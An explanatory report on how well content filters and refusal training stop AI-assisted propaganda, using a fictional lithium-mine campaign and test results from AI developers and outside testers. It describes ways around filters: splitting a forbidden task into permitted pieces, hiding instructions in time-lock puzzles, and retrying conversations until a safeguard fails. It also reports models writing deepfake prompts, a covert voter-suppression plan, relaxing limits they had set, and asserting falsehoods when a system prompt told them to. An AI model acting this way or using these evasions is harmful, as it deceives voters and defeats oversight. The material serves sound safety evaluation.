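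- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 true alerts
- 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990 false alerts

The filter's precision is 950 ÷ (950 + 99,990), or about 0.94%, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct, even though the filter misses only 50 of the conversations it should catch. If each alert took a reviewer two minutes, the company would need about 420 people working eight-hour days to read them all. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 10,500.

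If Llama Guard 3 kept the recall and false-positive rate from Meta's first test, its precision in this traffic would drop from 94.7% to about 0.2%. It might do better in practice, because everyday conversations about recipes and spreadsheets are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the benign texts in a safety test.

The company could raise the threshold so that the filter flags only the highest-scoring texts. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two use invented but plausible error rates for the same filter.

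| Threshold | Operations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 600 | about 1,000 | 37.5% |

With the high threshold, seven reviewers could handle the work, but the company would miss 400 conversations a day. The right threshold depends on what the company does with an alert. A company that blocks automatically needs a high one, because every false alert denies a legitimate customer a reply. A company that only lists conversations for later checking can use a lower one, though strangers may then read many innocent people's political conversations. *Poly-Guard* notes that the filters from Microsoft and Amazon don't reveal an underlying score, so deployers who use them can't set a precise threshold and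 must choose among the settings offered.

An overall false-positive rate of 1% also doesn't show which conversations are wrongly flagged. If 2% of the 10 million conversations concern politics and all the false alerts fall on them, the filter wrongly flags half of that day's political conversations. The Taiwanese result suggests that such clustering is a real possibility, even if this extreme case is unlikely.

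A second filter that kept 90% of the true alerts in the middle row and only 1% of the false ones would leave the company with 855 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, few enough for a small team to review. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which they probably don't. A harmless text that the first filter flagged resembled propaganda, so the second may well flag it too. Investigators can learn more by combining weak signals across an account than from any single text.

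### Checking claims against sources

A fact-checking filter compares a text's claims with what other sources report. Khan and colleagues built one that checks requests, although a deployer could run the same check on finished articles. A language model turned the claim in a request into a search query, a search service returned five documents, and the system removed any from sources listed as unreliable. A classifier then judged whether the remaining documents supported the claim. If they did, the model wrote the article, and if they contradicted it, the system steered the model towards refusing.

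The check reduced the production of false articles by up to 53%, but it also stopped many true ones. Given 400 requests based on verified facts, the model wrote nearly all the articles without the check and significantly fewer with it, apparently because the system treated a claim as false when it couldn't find clear support among five documents. Results were best for claims about the United States and often better when the search was in the language of the country concerned. A local journalist writing in Igbo about a real event would therefore be at more risk of a wrongful refusal than one writing in English about Washington.

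Fresh news is likely to be even harder for filters to judge. The false claims in this study came from fact-checking sites, so someone had already investigated and rebutted each one. When a dam at the mine starts leaking, no reliable outlet has reported it yet. A filter that requires confirmation would block a resident's accurate warning, while one that blocks only contradicted claims would let through an invented leak as easily as a real one. Reliable reports would arrive only after the hours when a warning or a lie matters most.

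Granite Guardian can check whether an answer is grounded in documents that the deployer supplies, which is a good way to catch claims the model made up. But the check only measures agreement with those documents, so someone still has to judge whether they are reliable. If one of them is an article from the consultancy's fake newspaper, The Valley Observer, a faithful summary of it will pass.

Fact-checking cannot settle opinions, because no source can confirm or refute a statement like "this mine will tear the valley apart". Propaganda often mixes such opinions with carefully chosen facts. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, therefore trained a classifier on 485 propaganda articles and 359 ordinary ones to recognise propaganda by its style. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.98 on its test set. The researchers also built classifiers for six techniques, including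 name-calling, appeals to fear and flag-waving.

The classifier did less well on new material. Jose and colleagues asked three language models to write articles that were not propaganda, and the classifier flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the flagged Llama articles contained slightly more propaganda techniques than the others. But the classifiers that detect individual techniques also flagged plain reporting. One flagged a sentence in which fans called a goalkeeper "useless", another a remark that sugar prices were "languishing", and a third a message from someone "praying for our state" after an earthquake. Better training might remove such mistakes, but it would not make the classifier safe for blocking political writing. Honest candidates also appeal to fear and patriotism, so even a perfect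 detector of those techniques would flag many campaign speeches.

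## Arguments about what a content check cannot know

Suppose a news agency reports that the province has approved the lithium mine's water permit. The story mentions 600 new jobs and quotes farmers downstream who worry about their wells. A customer gives the story to the marketing agent and asks for 300 words for readers in the northern valley, leading with the jobs. The same request could come from the editor of a real valley newspaper, from the mine's press office for a newsletter under the company's name, or from the consultancy for its fake newspaper, The Valley Observer.

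Better training would reduce the error rates found in published tests of filters. Several theorists argue that even the best possible filter would still make errors, though some of their arguments apply to propaganda much more than others.

### The same text from different senders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a text is harmful can depend on context the model doesn't have. They note that a phishing email reads like any other email. The harm lies in the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They think disinformation is similar, because an actor can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading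 information contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

A filter checking the request about the mine has both the agency's story and the rewrite, so it could detect that the rewrite omits the farmers' wells. That omission makes the article selective, and arguably propaganda, but the press office's signed newsletter would probably leave out the wells too. Comparing the two texts can't show whether the mine is concealing its role by publishing the article under a newspaper's name.

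OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to translate and write posts. Some appeared on Rybar's own social media accounts, but the same group also seems to have supplied posts to X and Telegram accounts that had no visible connection to Rybar.

A few added facts would settle most cases like the mine story.

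| Added fact | Suggests ordinary publishing | Suggests a covert campaign | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the article will appear | A newspaper with a known owner and staff | A month-old site with neither | The deployer, if its agent does the publishing |
| The byline | A real reporter, or the mining company | A reporter who doesn't exist | The deployer, if the customer asks the agent to invent one |
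| The customer's other requests | Local stories on many subjects | The same story slanted for and against the mine, for different sites | The developer or the deployer |
| Who is paying | The newspaper, or a sponsor the article names | The mine, which the article doesn't name as sponsor | Often only an outside investigator |

A calculation with made-up figures shows how ordinary facts like these can help identify a covert campaign when the article's text cannot. Suppose one in 1,000 of these requests comes from a covert campaign. If every sender uses the same words, reading them leaves the probability at one in 1,000. Suppose also that 40% of covert campaigns order an anti-mine version for another site, but only 1% of honest customers do (an agency with two clients, for example). If the customer has ordered one, the probability rises to about 4%. If the customer also wants a reporter invented,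 as half of covert campaigns do but only one in 200 honest customers does, it rises to about 80%. The calculation treats the two clues as independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write that judging a whole account, with perhaps hundreds of queries, is far easier than judging each query alone. They also accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whoever asks for it, and that a blanket refusal can be worthwhile if it does little harm to honest users. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a rule that excludes either is unhelpful. A ban on posts by invented residents does little harm to honest customers, but a ban on rewriting news for regional readers would make the agent useless to local newspapers.

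Withholding context also takes discipline. Anthropic found Iranian operators who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with Claude. The case doesn't show how common such slips are, since more careful operators may have escaped notice.

### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

A filter that judged every message correctly could still fail, because a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something the policy forbids. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a mosaic in *LLM Censorship*. The filter checks one piece at a time and has no access to the others or to the plan for combining them. The user must know how to assemble the pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues consider a serious practical limit. That limit is weak for propaganda, since anyone who can run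 a website can put seventy rewritten articles on seventy sites.

Their main formal result concerns coded text. It assumes that a policy forbids a meaning, so a coded version is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. It also assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter examines only the output, without access to the user's code. Any text might then be a forbidden one in code, so if the policy forbids anything, a filter that has to rule out every forbidden meaning must block every text. The set of permitted texts P is therefore either ∅ (nothing) or Σⁿ, the set of all texts up to the maximum length n.

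The proof depends on treating a possible hidden meaning as an actual one. A deployer willing to accept a small risk can ignore the remote chance that an article about jobs is a coded message. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the proof doesn't cover checks that read the user's request along with the output. And propaganda has to reach people who don't know the code, so an agent that publishes the article for residents of the northern valley has to pass plain text to the publishing tool, where a filter can check it.

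*Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a follow-up by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), quantifies how much usefulness is lost by guarding against composition. It measures how much each answer increases an adversary's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If each of k independent answers leaks at most ε, the total leak can reach kε. To keep 100 answers within a total of 5 units, a deployer would have to limit each to 0.05. One method the paper analyses does this by withholding answers at random. If a single answer could otherwise leak a full unit, the method would answer only one request in twenty, for honest and dishonest users alike. The paper compares the problem of composition to data privacy, where removing names from records failed to protect people because combinations of other details still identified them.

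This measure suits dangerous knowledge much better than propaganda. The consultancy learns nothing from a rewritten article, because the facts were already in the agency's story. It gets labour, and the large amount it needs leaves more evidence for a deployer that keeps records. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account run from a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, and the operation sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, an important sign of coordination that nobody could have detected from one article.

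Suppose one in every 100 of the consultancy's requests gives it away, for example by asking for the life story of a reporter who doesn't exist. The chance of sending 100 requests without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 500 requests it is under 1%. This is the strongest argument for imperfect filters, but it assumes the slips are independent. The prompts behind the 70 sites all demanded the same fixed format, and a filter that passes such a template once may well pass it every time. High volume also makes honest customers more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a newspaper that sends 500 has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, so a company that closed accounts after a single flag would lose many of its best customers.

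An agent that plans a campaign, writes the articles and publishes them has most of the evidence of the campaign in its own working files. An actor can avoid some of this exposure by dividing the work among accounts or companies, but then has to coordinate the pieces and loses much of the benefit of using an agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors that followed an agent's actions were good at distinguishing split-up harmful tasks from harmless ones, but often raised the alarm too early or too late.

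### A filter with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle gives a number r and asks the solver to square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

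f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the answer is 16, and a solver who knows only those numbers needs ten squarings, one after another. The person who made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. Dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for the solver to factor and t is very large.

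If someone locks an instruction inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, a model with enough time can solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that must answer much sooner can't read it. Ball and colleagues show that the locked request can be indistinguishable from an honest one, so the filter can't tell that there is a puzzle.

Their theorem makes several assumptions about the two sides:

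- The adversary needs only modest computing power and, unlike the user in the coded-text proof, shares no secret with anyone.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Honest requests vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The model looks for these puzzles and obeys what it finds.

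The last assumption is the most artificial. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that the model behind the marketing agent is one. In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) answer that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one exception defeats it. That is a good argument against a regulator who wants a single filter to guarantee the safety of all models, but it has less force against a company that filters its own model and can test the two together.

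The later version also concludes that companies must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. OpenAI has devoted 16% of computing to safety reasoning in some launches, which would be far too little. But this requirement is for a guarantee against the worst possible adversary, and a deployer may reasonably settle for making most campaigns slower and more expensive.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this result, they assume that harm emerges only later, by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access. Propaganda seems much like this, since the effect of the mine article depends on what readers believe about The Valley Observer. But the filter in the proof fails because the output contains a puzzle that can be solved later, but not in the time the filter has.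 The main problem with the mine article, which contains no such puzzle, is that a filter cannot find out who owns the newspaper by studying the text, so extra computing power would do little to help.

### Limits of principle and limits of information

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every false statement is not, because no algorithm can determine the truth of every statement, even in arithmetic. Under an undecidable policy, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

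This is a limit of principle that better engineering will not remove. But we can infer very little from it about how often a filter fails in practice. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of real traffic, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error. They recommend that policies state a tolerated error rate for a specific use and adversary. The marketing business might aim to flag no more than one honest rewrite in 1,000 while catching half the customers who run several fake newspapers. It could test itself against that target, but not against a promise to stop all propaganda.

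The theorem doesn't apply to the rule against hidden sponsorship, because Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. The mine article is acceptable in the company newsletter but forbidden in The Valley Observer, so no check of the text alone can apply the rule, however much computing power it has. A very simple program could apply it with a reliable record of who paid and where the article appeared. The deployer's difficulty is therefore missing information. It can get some of this from its own logs and from the agent's publishing tool, but it may never see the contract between the mine and the consultancy.

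Composition is also mostly a problem of missing information, because someone who could see all the pieces would often recognise the campaign, even if the actor had split the work among several companies.

Some disputes would remain even with complete information. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users did newsroom work for Russian state media, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who turned local news into Russian-language articles. Several outlets repeated the same story so that it seemed independently confirmed, which is deceptive by almost any standard. But if an article had appeared only on Sputnik's own channel, under Sputnik's name, two people who knew everything about how it was made could still disagree about whether an AI company should have helped write it.

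## Tests of refusal in conversation

Developers train their models to refuse requests such as one to invent fifty residents, but a request to rewrite a news story about the lithium mine gives a model no reason to refuse. In 2026, Anthropic's models declined almost every plainly harmful election request in the company's own tests, while outside testers got convincing election fakes from every image tool they tried. Both results can be right because they mostly concern different products and kinds of request.

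### How models learn to refuse

In the first stage of training, a language model only learns to continue text, and it will continue a false notice about polling hours as readily as a true one. In post-training, the developer teaches it to behave as an assistant, typically by showing it examples of good replies, then having it write several replies to the same request and rewarding the ones that people, or another model, prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of the models' test results, mentions crowd workers who choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic also uses what it calls character training, which rewards replies that reflect a chosen set of values and traits.

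This process gives the model a tendency to refuse certain things, not a list of forbidden requests. The model can therefore refuse a harmful request even if its wording never appeared in training, but it can also refuse a harmless request that looks similar. Suppose the trainers reward a model for refusing to write the false claim that polling stations close at five, and never reward it for writing the correction. It might learn to refuse anything about closing times, including a notice from the electoral authority.

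For this reason, good tests pair harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subjects. Testers report the share of each kind that the model refuses, and the share for legitimate requests is called the over-refusal rate. As with filters, neither figure means much without the other. Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal, because a response can begin by refusing and then supply part of what the user wanted.

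### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic tests Claude with 600 prompts based on how people actually talk to it about elections. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In September, Mythos 5.1 declined all but one of the 300 harmful prompts (99.67%) and refused none of the legitimate ones.

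A test cannot distinguish safer models from less safe ones when almost every model scores 100%. Each prompt is also a single message that breaks the rules by itself, which a careful actor would avoid sending. Anthropic therefore also runs multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user pursues a goal over a whole conversation. Its policy experts describe the user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the role. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

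In April, Opus 4.7 passed 94% of the conversations in a multi-turn test on influence operations, and Sonnet 4.6 passed 90%. In July, Anthropic introduced a separate multi-turn test on elections with the release of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The September system card gives results for five models on both the paired prompts and the election test.

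Each cell in the table gives a model's result through the API first and on claude.ai second. The API is the programming interface that businesses use to build on Claude, and Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, has a system prompt that includes instructions on political neutrality.

| Model | Harmful prompts declined | Legitimate prompts refused | Multi-turn conversations handled appropriately |
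|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 on claude.ai) | 99.67% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 90% (± 5) / 88% (± 6) |
| Opus 5 | 100% / 100% | 0.17% / 0.33% | 91% (± 4) / 91% (± 5) |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% (± 4) / 87% (± 4) |
| Fable 5 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0.67% | 88% (± 6) / 93% (± 5) |
| Mythos 5 | 100% / not offered | 0% / not offered | 93% (± 5) / not offered |

The multi-turn scores are too close together, given their error bars, to rank the models. Claude scored 94% in April and 90% in September, but on different tests, so the lower figure doesn't show that it got worse.

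The system prompt made no clear difference to the multi-turn election results, but it raised Fable 5.1's multi-turn score on suicide and self-harm from 60% to 94%. This may be because the prompt contains detailed guidance on self-harm, whereas telling a model to be neutral is the wrong way to stop deception. A neutral model could still help both sides of the mine referendum invent supporters.

A 10% failure rate matters more when the user can start again. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of failing, an actor who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real failures probably cluster, with some schemes working immediately and others never working, and some of the failures may have given the user little of value. Twenty attempts would also be recorded in Anthropic's logs. The tests didn't include the extra safeguards on Anthropic's live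 products, such as real-time probes and later investigation, so those products should be somewhat harder to misuse than the models were in the tests.

These results already describe an earlier version of the model. Anthropic announced the successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Refusals that still help the user

In one of the September test conversations, the simulated user asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities and reframed the request several times. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but while explaining its refusal, it described how someone could construct such a list. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the task easier. A grader who checked only whether the model had produced the list would have missed the problem.

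Partial help can also be the right response. When a simulated user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 worked on the scene but withheld the script of the call because the script would work just as well outside the novel. That seems sensible, since someone could read it to real voters right away. The novelist can write the missing dialogue without much trouble, although a propagandist can too.

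Anthropic's newest multi-turn test on influence operations, which replaced an older one in September, is stricter about partial help. A model fails if it helps towards a harmful outcome, even if it stops before finishing. The test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. In some scenarios, the user wants a network of fictitious citizens for live platforms, a state's preferred story adapted to a new audience, or profiles of dissidents. The simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose gradually, often through ordinary-looking tasks such as editing copy, debugging code or sorting posts.

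This is much closer to how the mining consultancy would behave than a blunt request for election lies. The model still has an advantage because the deception comes out during the conversation, which the consultancy would try to prevent. The test can't measure how often a model would help with a campaign whose purpose never appeared in its input.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 generally refused the most harmful parts of these requests. In one case, it helped with legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but refused to produce a coordinated posting schedule or fictitious account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. But across subjects, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed slightly more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by framings that made a harmful request look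 legitimate.

Two other findings matter to businesses that build agents on Mythos 5.1. The model accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so a consultant who claimed to have the residents' permission to speak for them might get further. When it judged the harm to be low, it was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew to be false. A marketing business could write such a prompt without meaning harm, for instance by telling its agent to always present the customer's claims as established facts.

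### What outside testers found

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI publish less about their safeguards. OpenAI's election statement gives no refusal rates, and Bernard found little from the other three. The best evidence on their products comes from outside testers, especially the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

The Brennan Center ran its main study between February and August 2026 and published it as an expert brief, "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?". In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), a member of the team explains that the researchers drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers and first presented six chatbots with common false claims about US elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six consistently declined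 to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

This result is encouraging, but it measures whether a chatbot will agree with a falsehood, and a propagandist doesn't need agreement. The researchers next asked for help making false evidence. Lawrence Norden, one of the brief's authors, described this test in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). All the major chatbots helped the team work out how to request convincing material. The team then asked for 100 prompts to feed into image and video tools, to show that someone could do this in bulk. Most of the chatbots refused this request because the material would be deceptive.

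Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote all 100 prompts. Its reply included a warning that some of them could lead to civil unrest, but also a note that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. When the team repeated the request later, Grok left out that note and still wrote the prompts.

Using the prompts, the team got deceptive and often convincing media from every tool it tried. The results included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the team had not requested, which made the fakes more persuasive.

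Several of the refusals were easy to bypass. One version of ChatGPT agreed to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security only if it could label the memo as fictional, and then refused to remove the label. A faster version of the same product removed it on request. Runway, a tool for making images and video, produced a requested scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Another company's tool then put the ballots back. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal would sometimes be better than a substitution that anyone can reverse.

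The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons and no longer produced the occasional realistic fake. Its faster version drew a cartoon of the Homeland Security memo, and its slower version refused. Meta AI had become more permissive. It made a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, which it had refused to make in April. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, which makes fakes harder to recognise but doesn't show that Gemini is more willing to create them. The title therefore seems to overstate the reported changes a little.

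In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) also conclude from tests of six popular models that users can easily bypass their election safeguards. Norden helped write the Brennan brief, so it would be unwise to count the two as independent confirmation.

Anthropic's text models have failed outside the laboratory too. In October, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 eventually complied in a long conversation and wrote an 11-page plan for a covert social media operation to discourage Americans from voting. Claude's training should stop it from writing such a document, and the model was still available two weeks before the midterm elections. However, one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and the plan might contain little that an experienced campaign consultant didn't already know.

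### Why developers and outsiders get different results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different types of media. Claude produces only text, so Anthropic's figures don't show whether Gemini or Meta AI will fake a photograph. Most of the chatbots did fairly well in the Brennan Center's text tests. The worst results involved images, audio and video, and none of the companies' election statements gives a refusal rate for those.

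Image requests may also be harder to judge. A written request for a false story about ballot fraud usually contains the false claim, but a request for a picture of someone putting envelopes into a drop box may not, because the claim can be added later in a caption. An image tool that refused all such scenes would also refuse a newspaper illustrating an article about postal voting.

The choice of prompts can affect the results in either direction. Anthropic draws on patterns it has seen in real use, which makes its test realistic for typical users but perhaps not for unusually determined ones. The Brennan researchers looked for prompts that would produce convincing fakes, so their tests are better for learning what is possible than for estimating how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

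The two groups also count failures differently. Anthropic reports the share of requests or conversations that a model handles well, whereas the Brennan Center's main finding was that every tool produced some convincing fakes. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 would also have failed, because it mishandled about one in ten multi-turn conversations about elections. An average can hide a serious weakness in one scenario, while reporting only that a failure occurred can make a tool that fails once in a hundred attempts look as bad as one that fails every time. A useful outside audit would publish all its attempts, including those that didn't get past the safeguards.

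Anthropic isn't always the more lenient grader, though. The Runway image would probably count as a failure under the rule in Anthropic's new test on influence operations, since the tool supplied most of a deceptive scene.

A persistent person can also try tactics that a simulated user may not. Anthropic's simulated users follow a written description, so they explore the tactics that its experts thought of. A journalist can notice a weak refusal and spend the next hour on it. But human testers are slow and expensive, and can't hold hundreds of conversations each time a company updates a model. The difference in what human and simulated testers try should shrink as simulated users get better at improvising.

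Results also depend on the model version. Stokel-Walker tested Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's September figures cover later models, so the plan to discourage voting doesn't contradict them. A malicious actor can exploit differences between versions, and the ChatGPT memo showed that this can be as simple as switching to a faster version of the same product. The Brennan Center's repeat tests also show that later versions aren't always safer. A deployer that switches models to save money should test the new one before customers use it.

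Some outside tests measure the quality of chatbots' answers rather than refusal. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism, assessed six leading models on matters such as the accuracy of their voting information and the quality of their sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A chatbot that makes such errors is misinformed, but it could still refuse every request to write propaganda.

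The two problems can occur in one conversation. In the Brennan study, half of the chatbots' responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, even though the chatbots rejected the conspiracy theories. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude explained well why this was implausible, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. That answer would probably pass a refusal test, even though a fact-checker would reject it.

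### The cost to legitimate political requests

According to Anthropic's figures, refusal training now blocks very few legitimate requests about elections. Each of the five models in the September card refused at most two of the 300 legitimate prompts. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model never refuses such requests, since a model that wrongly refused 1% of them would have about a 5% chance of answering all 300.

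Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is more demanding. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing views on 150 topics, including requests to argue a position or write a funny story in support of one. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 evidently still refuses partisan writing more often than the milder requests in the election test, even though parties and campaigners do such writing all the time.

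A model could have a low refusal rate and still favor one side in a campaign if it wrote jokes about one party but declined to write them about the other. The same test therefore also scores whether the model answers both prompts in a pair with similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from prompts that asked for funny political stories or asked the model to persuade the user.

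Stricter instructions also lead to more refusals of legitimate requests. Across all 16 policy areas that Anthropic tests, the claude.ai system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, and the refusal rate on legitimate requests from zero to 0.34%. The trade-off seems worthwhile, at least if the extra refusals don't fall mostly on people asking about politics.

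Since October, OpenAI has turned requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, into stylised illustrations instead of refusing them. OpenAI says this leaves room for social commentary. A cartoon will often be enough for a satirist, but not for a film-maker who needs a realistic scene of ballot tampering. The policy also doesn't prevent deceptive cartoons, such as a drawing with the wrong polling hours, although OpenAI's rules still forbid using one to interfere with an election.

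Outside testers have provided much less evidence about how often tools refuse legitimate requests. Ahmed and Norden describe no legitimate image requests alongside the Brennan Center's deceptive ones, so a tool that refused every request for a picture of a ballot box would have scored best. Adding requests for campaign posters, news illustrations and voter education leaflets to the next round would show whether a company had made its safeguards more precise or had blocked the whole subject.

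The business that runs the marketing agent can run a small test of this kind. It could collect 50 requests that honest political customers send, write 50 that it wants the agent to refuse, and run them all with its own system prompt and the exact model it plans to use. Several of the tests should be whole conversations in which the customer changes the story after a refusal. An agent that refused all 50 harmful requests could still have a failure rate of about 6%, but the test would reveal a system prompt that had undone the developer's training, or one that made the agent so cautious that it wouldn't write a council candidate's speech.

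## Simulated campaigns that test agents with tools

Testing whether a model refuses to help with a covert campaign doesn't measure what an agent could do with fake accounts, a posting tool and several weeks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has tested this capability by having its models run influence operations on simulated social media. In April, versions with reduced refusal training still needed a person to direct most steps. In September, one such version scored too close to the maximum for the test to measure how capable it was. The fully trained versions refused the same tasks.

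The scores and refusals measure an agent's capability and willingness, respectively, to run such a campaign. They don't measure whether the campaign would change anyone's mind, because the people it targets are simulated too.

### How Anthropic's test works

Anthropic introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The agent gets tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how posts perform on several simulated platforms. It has to run a campaign over several simulated weeks.

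In one scenario, a user tells the agent to fake a grassroots movement to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, the agent has to find demographic divisions within a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.

The simulated platforms also obstruct the agent by banning accounts and limiting how often it can post. If an agent is running 40 accounts in favour of the lithium mine and the platform bans 12 of them, a weak agent might keep scheduling posts for the banned accounts, while a stronger one would notice the loss and reorganise the campaign. Current models can all write a fluent post, so their ability to sustain a long project probably distinguishes them better than their prose does.

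Anthropic runs the test on helpful-only versions of its models, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse. Testing the ordinary versions would mostly measure how often they refuse. The helpful-only score is closer to an upper bound, because it shows what an actor might get from the model if every refusal failed.

### What the models could do in April

Each scenario originally had 70 success criteria, and Anthropic reported the average share that each model met.

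| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview therefore met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the voter-suppression scenario and about 29 in the other. These scores don't measure how much of a real campaign it could run, because an agent could meet dozens of criteria for planning and writing and still fail if its personas contradicted each other. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and could not, by itself, manage personas and networks effectively, coordinate the delivery of content or carry out social engineering at scale. Outside evaluators' results were consistent with this assessment.

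All three models did worse at polarisation than at attacking one candidate, Opus 4.6 by more than 20 percentage points. Deciding which divisions to exploit may take more judgement, or the criteria for polarisation may have been harder to meet.

The fully trained versions completed close to 0% of the tasks, generally because they refused at the start. This is good evidence that refusal training stops models from complying with open requests to suppress votes. However, the mining consultancy would hide its purpose. A deployer would learn much more from a simulation that gave the fully trained model the same tools and a cover story than from another near-zero score on a request that plainly breaks the rules.

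### Thresholds for manipulation

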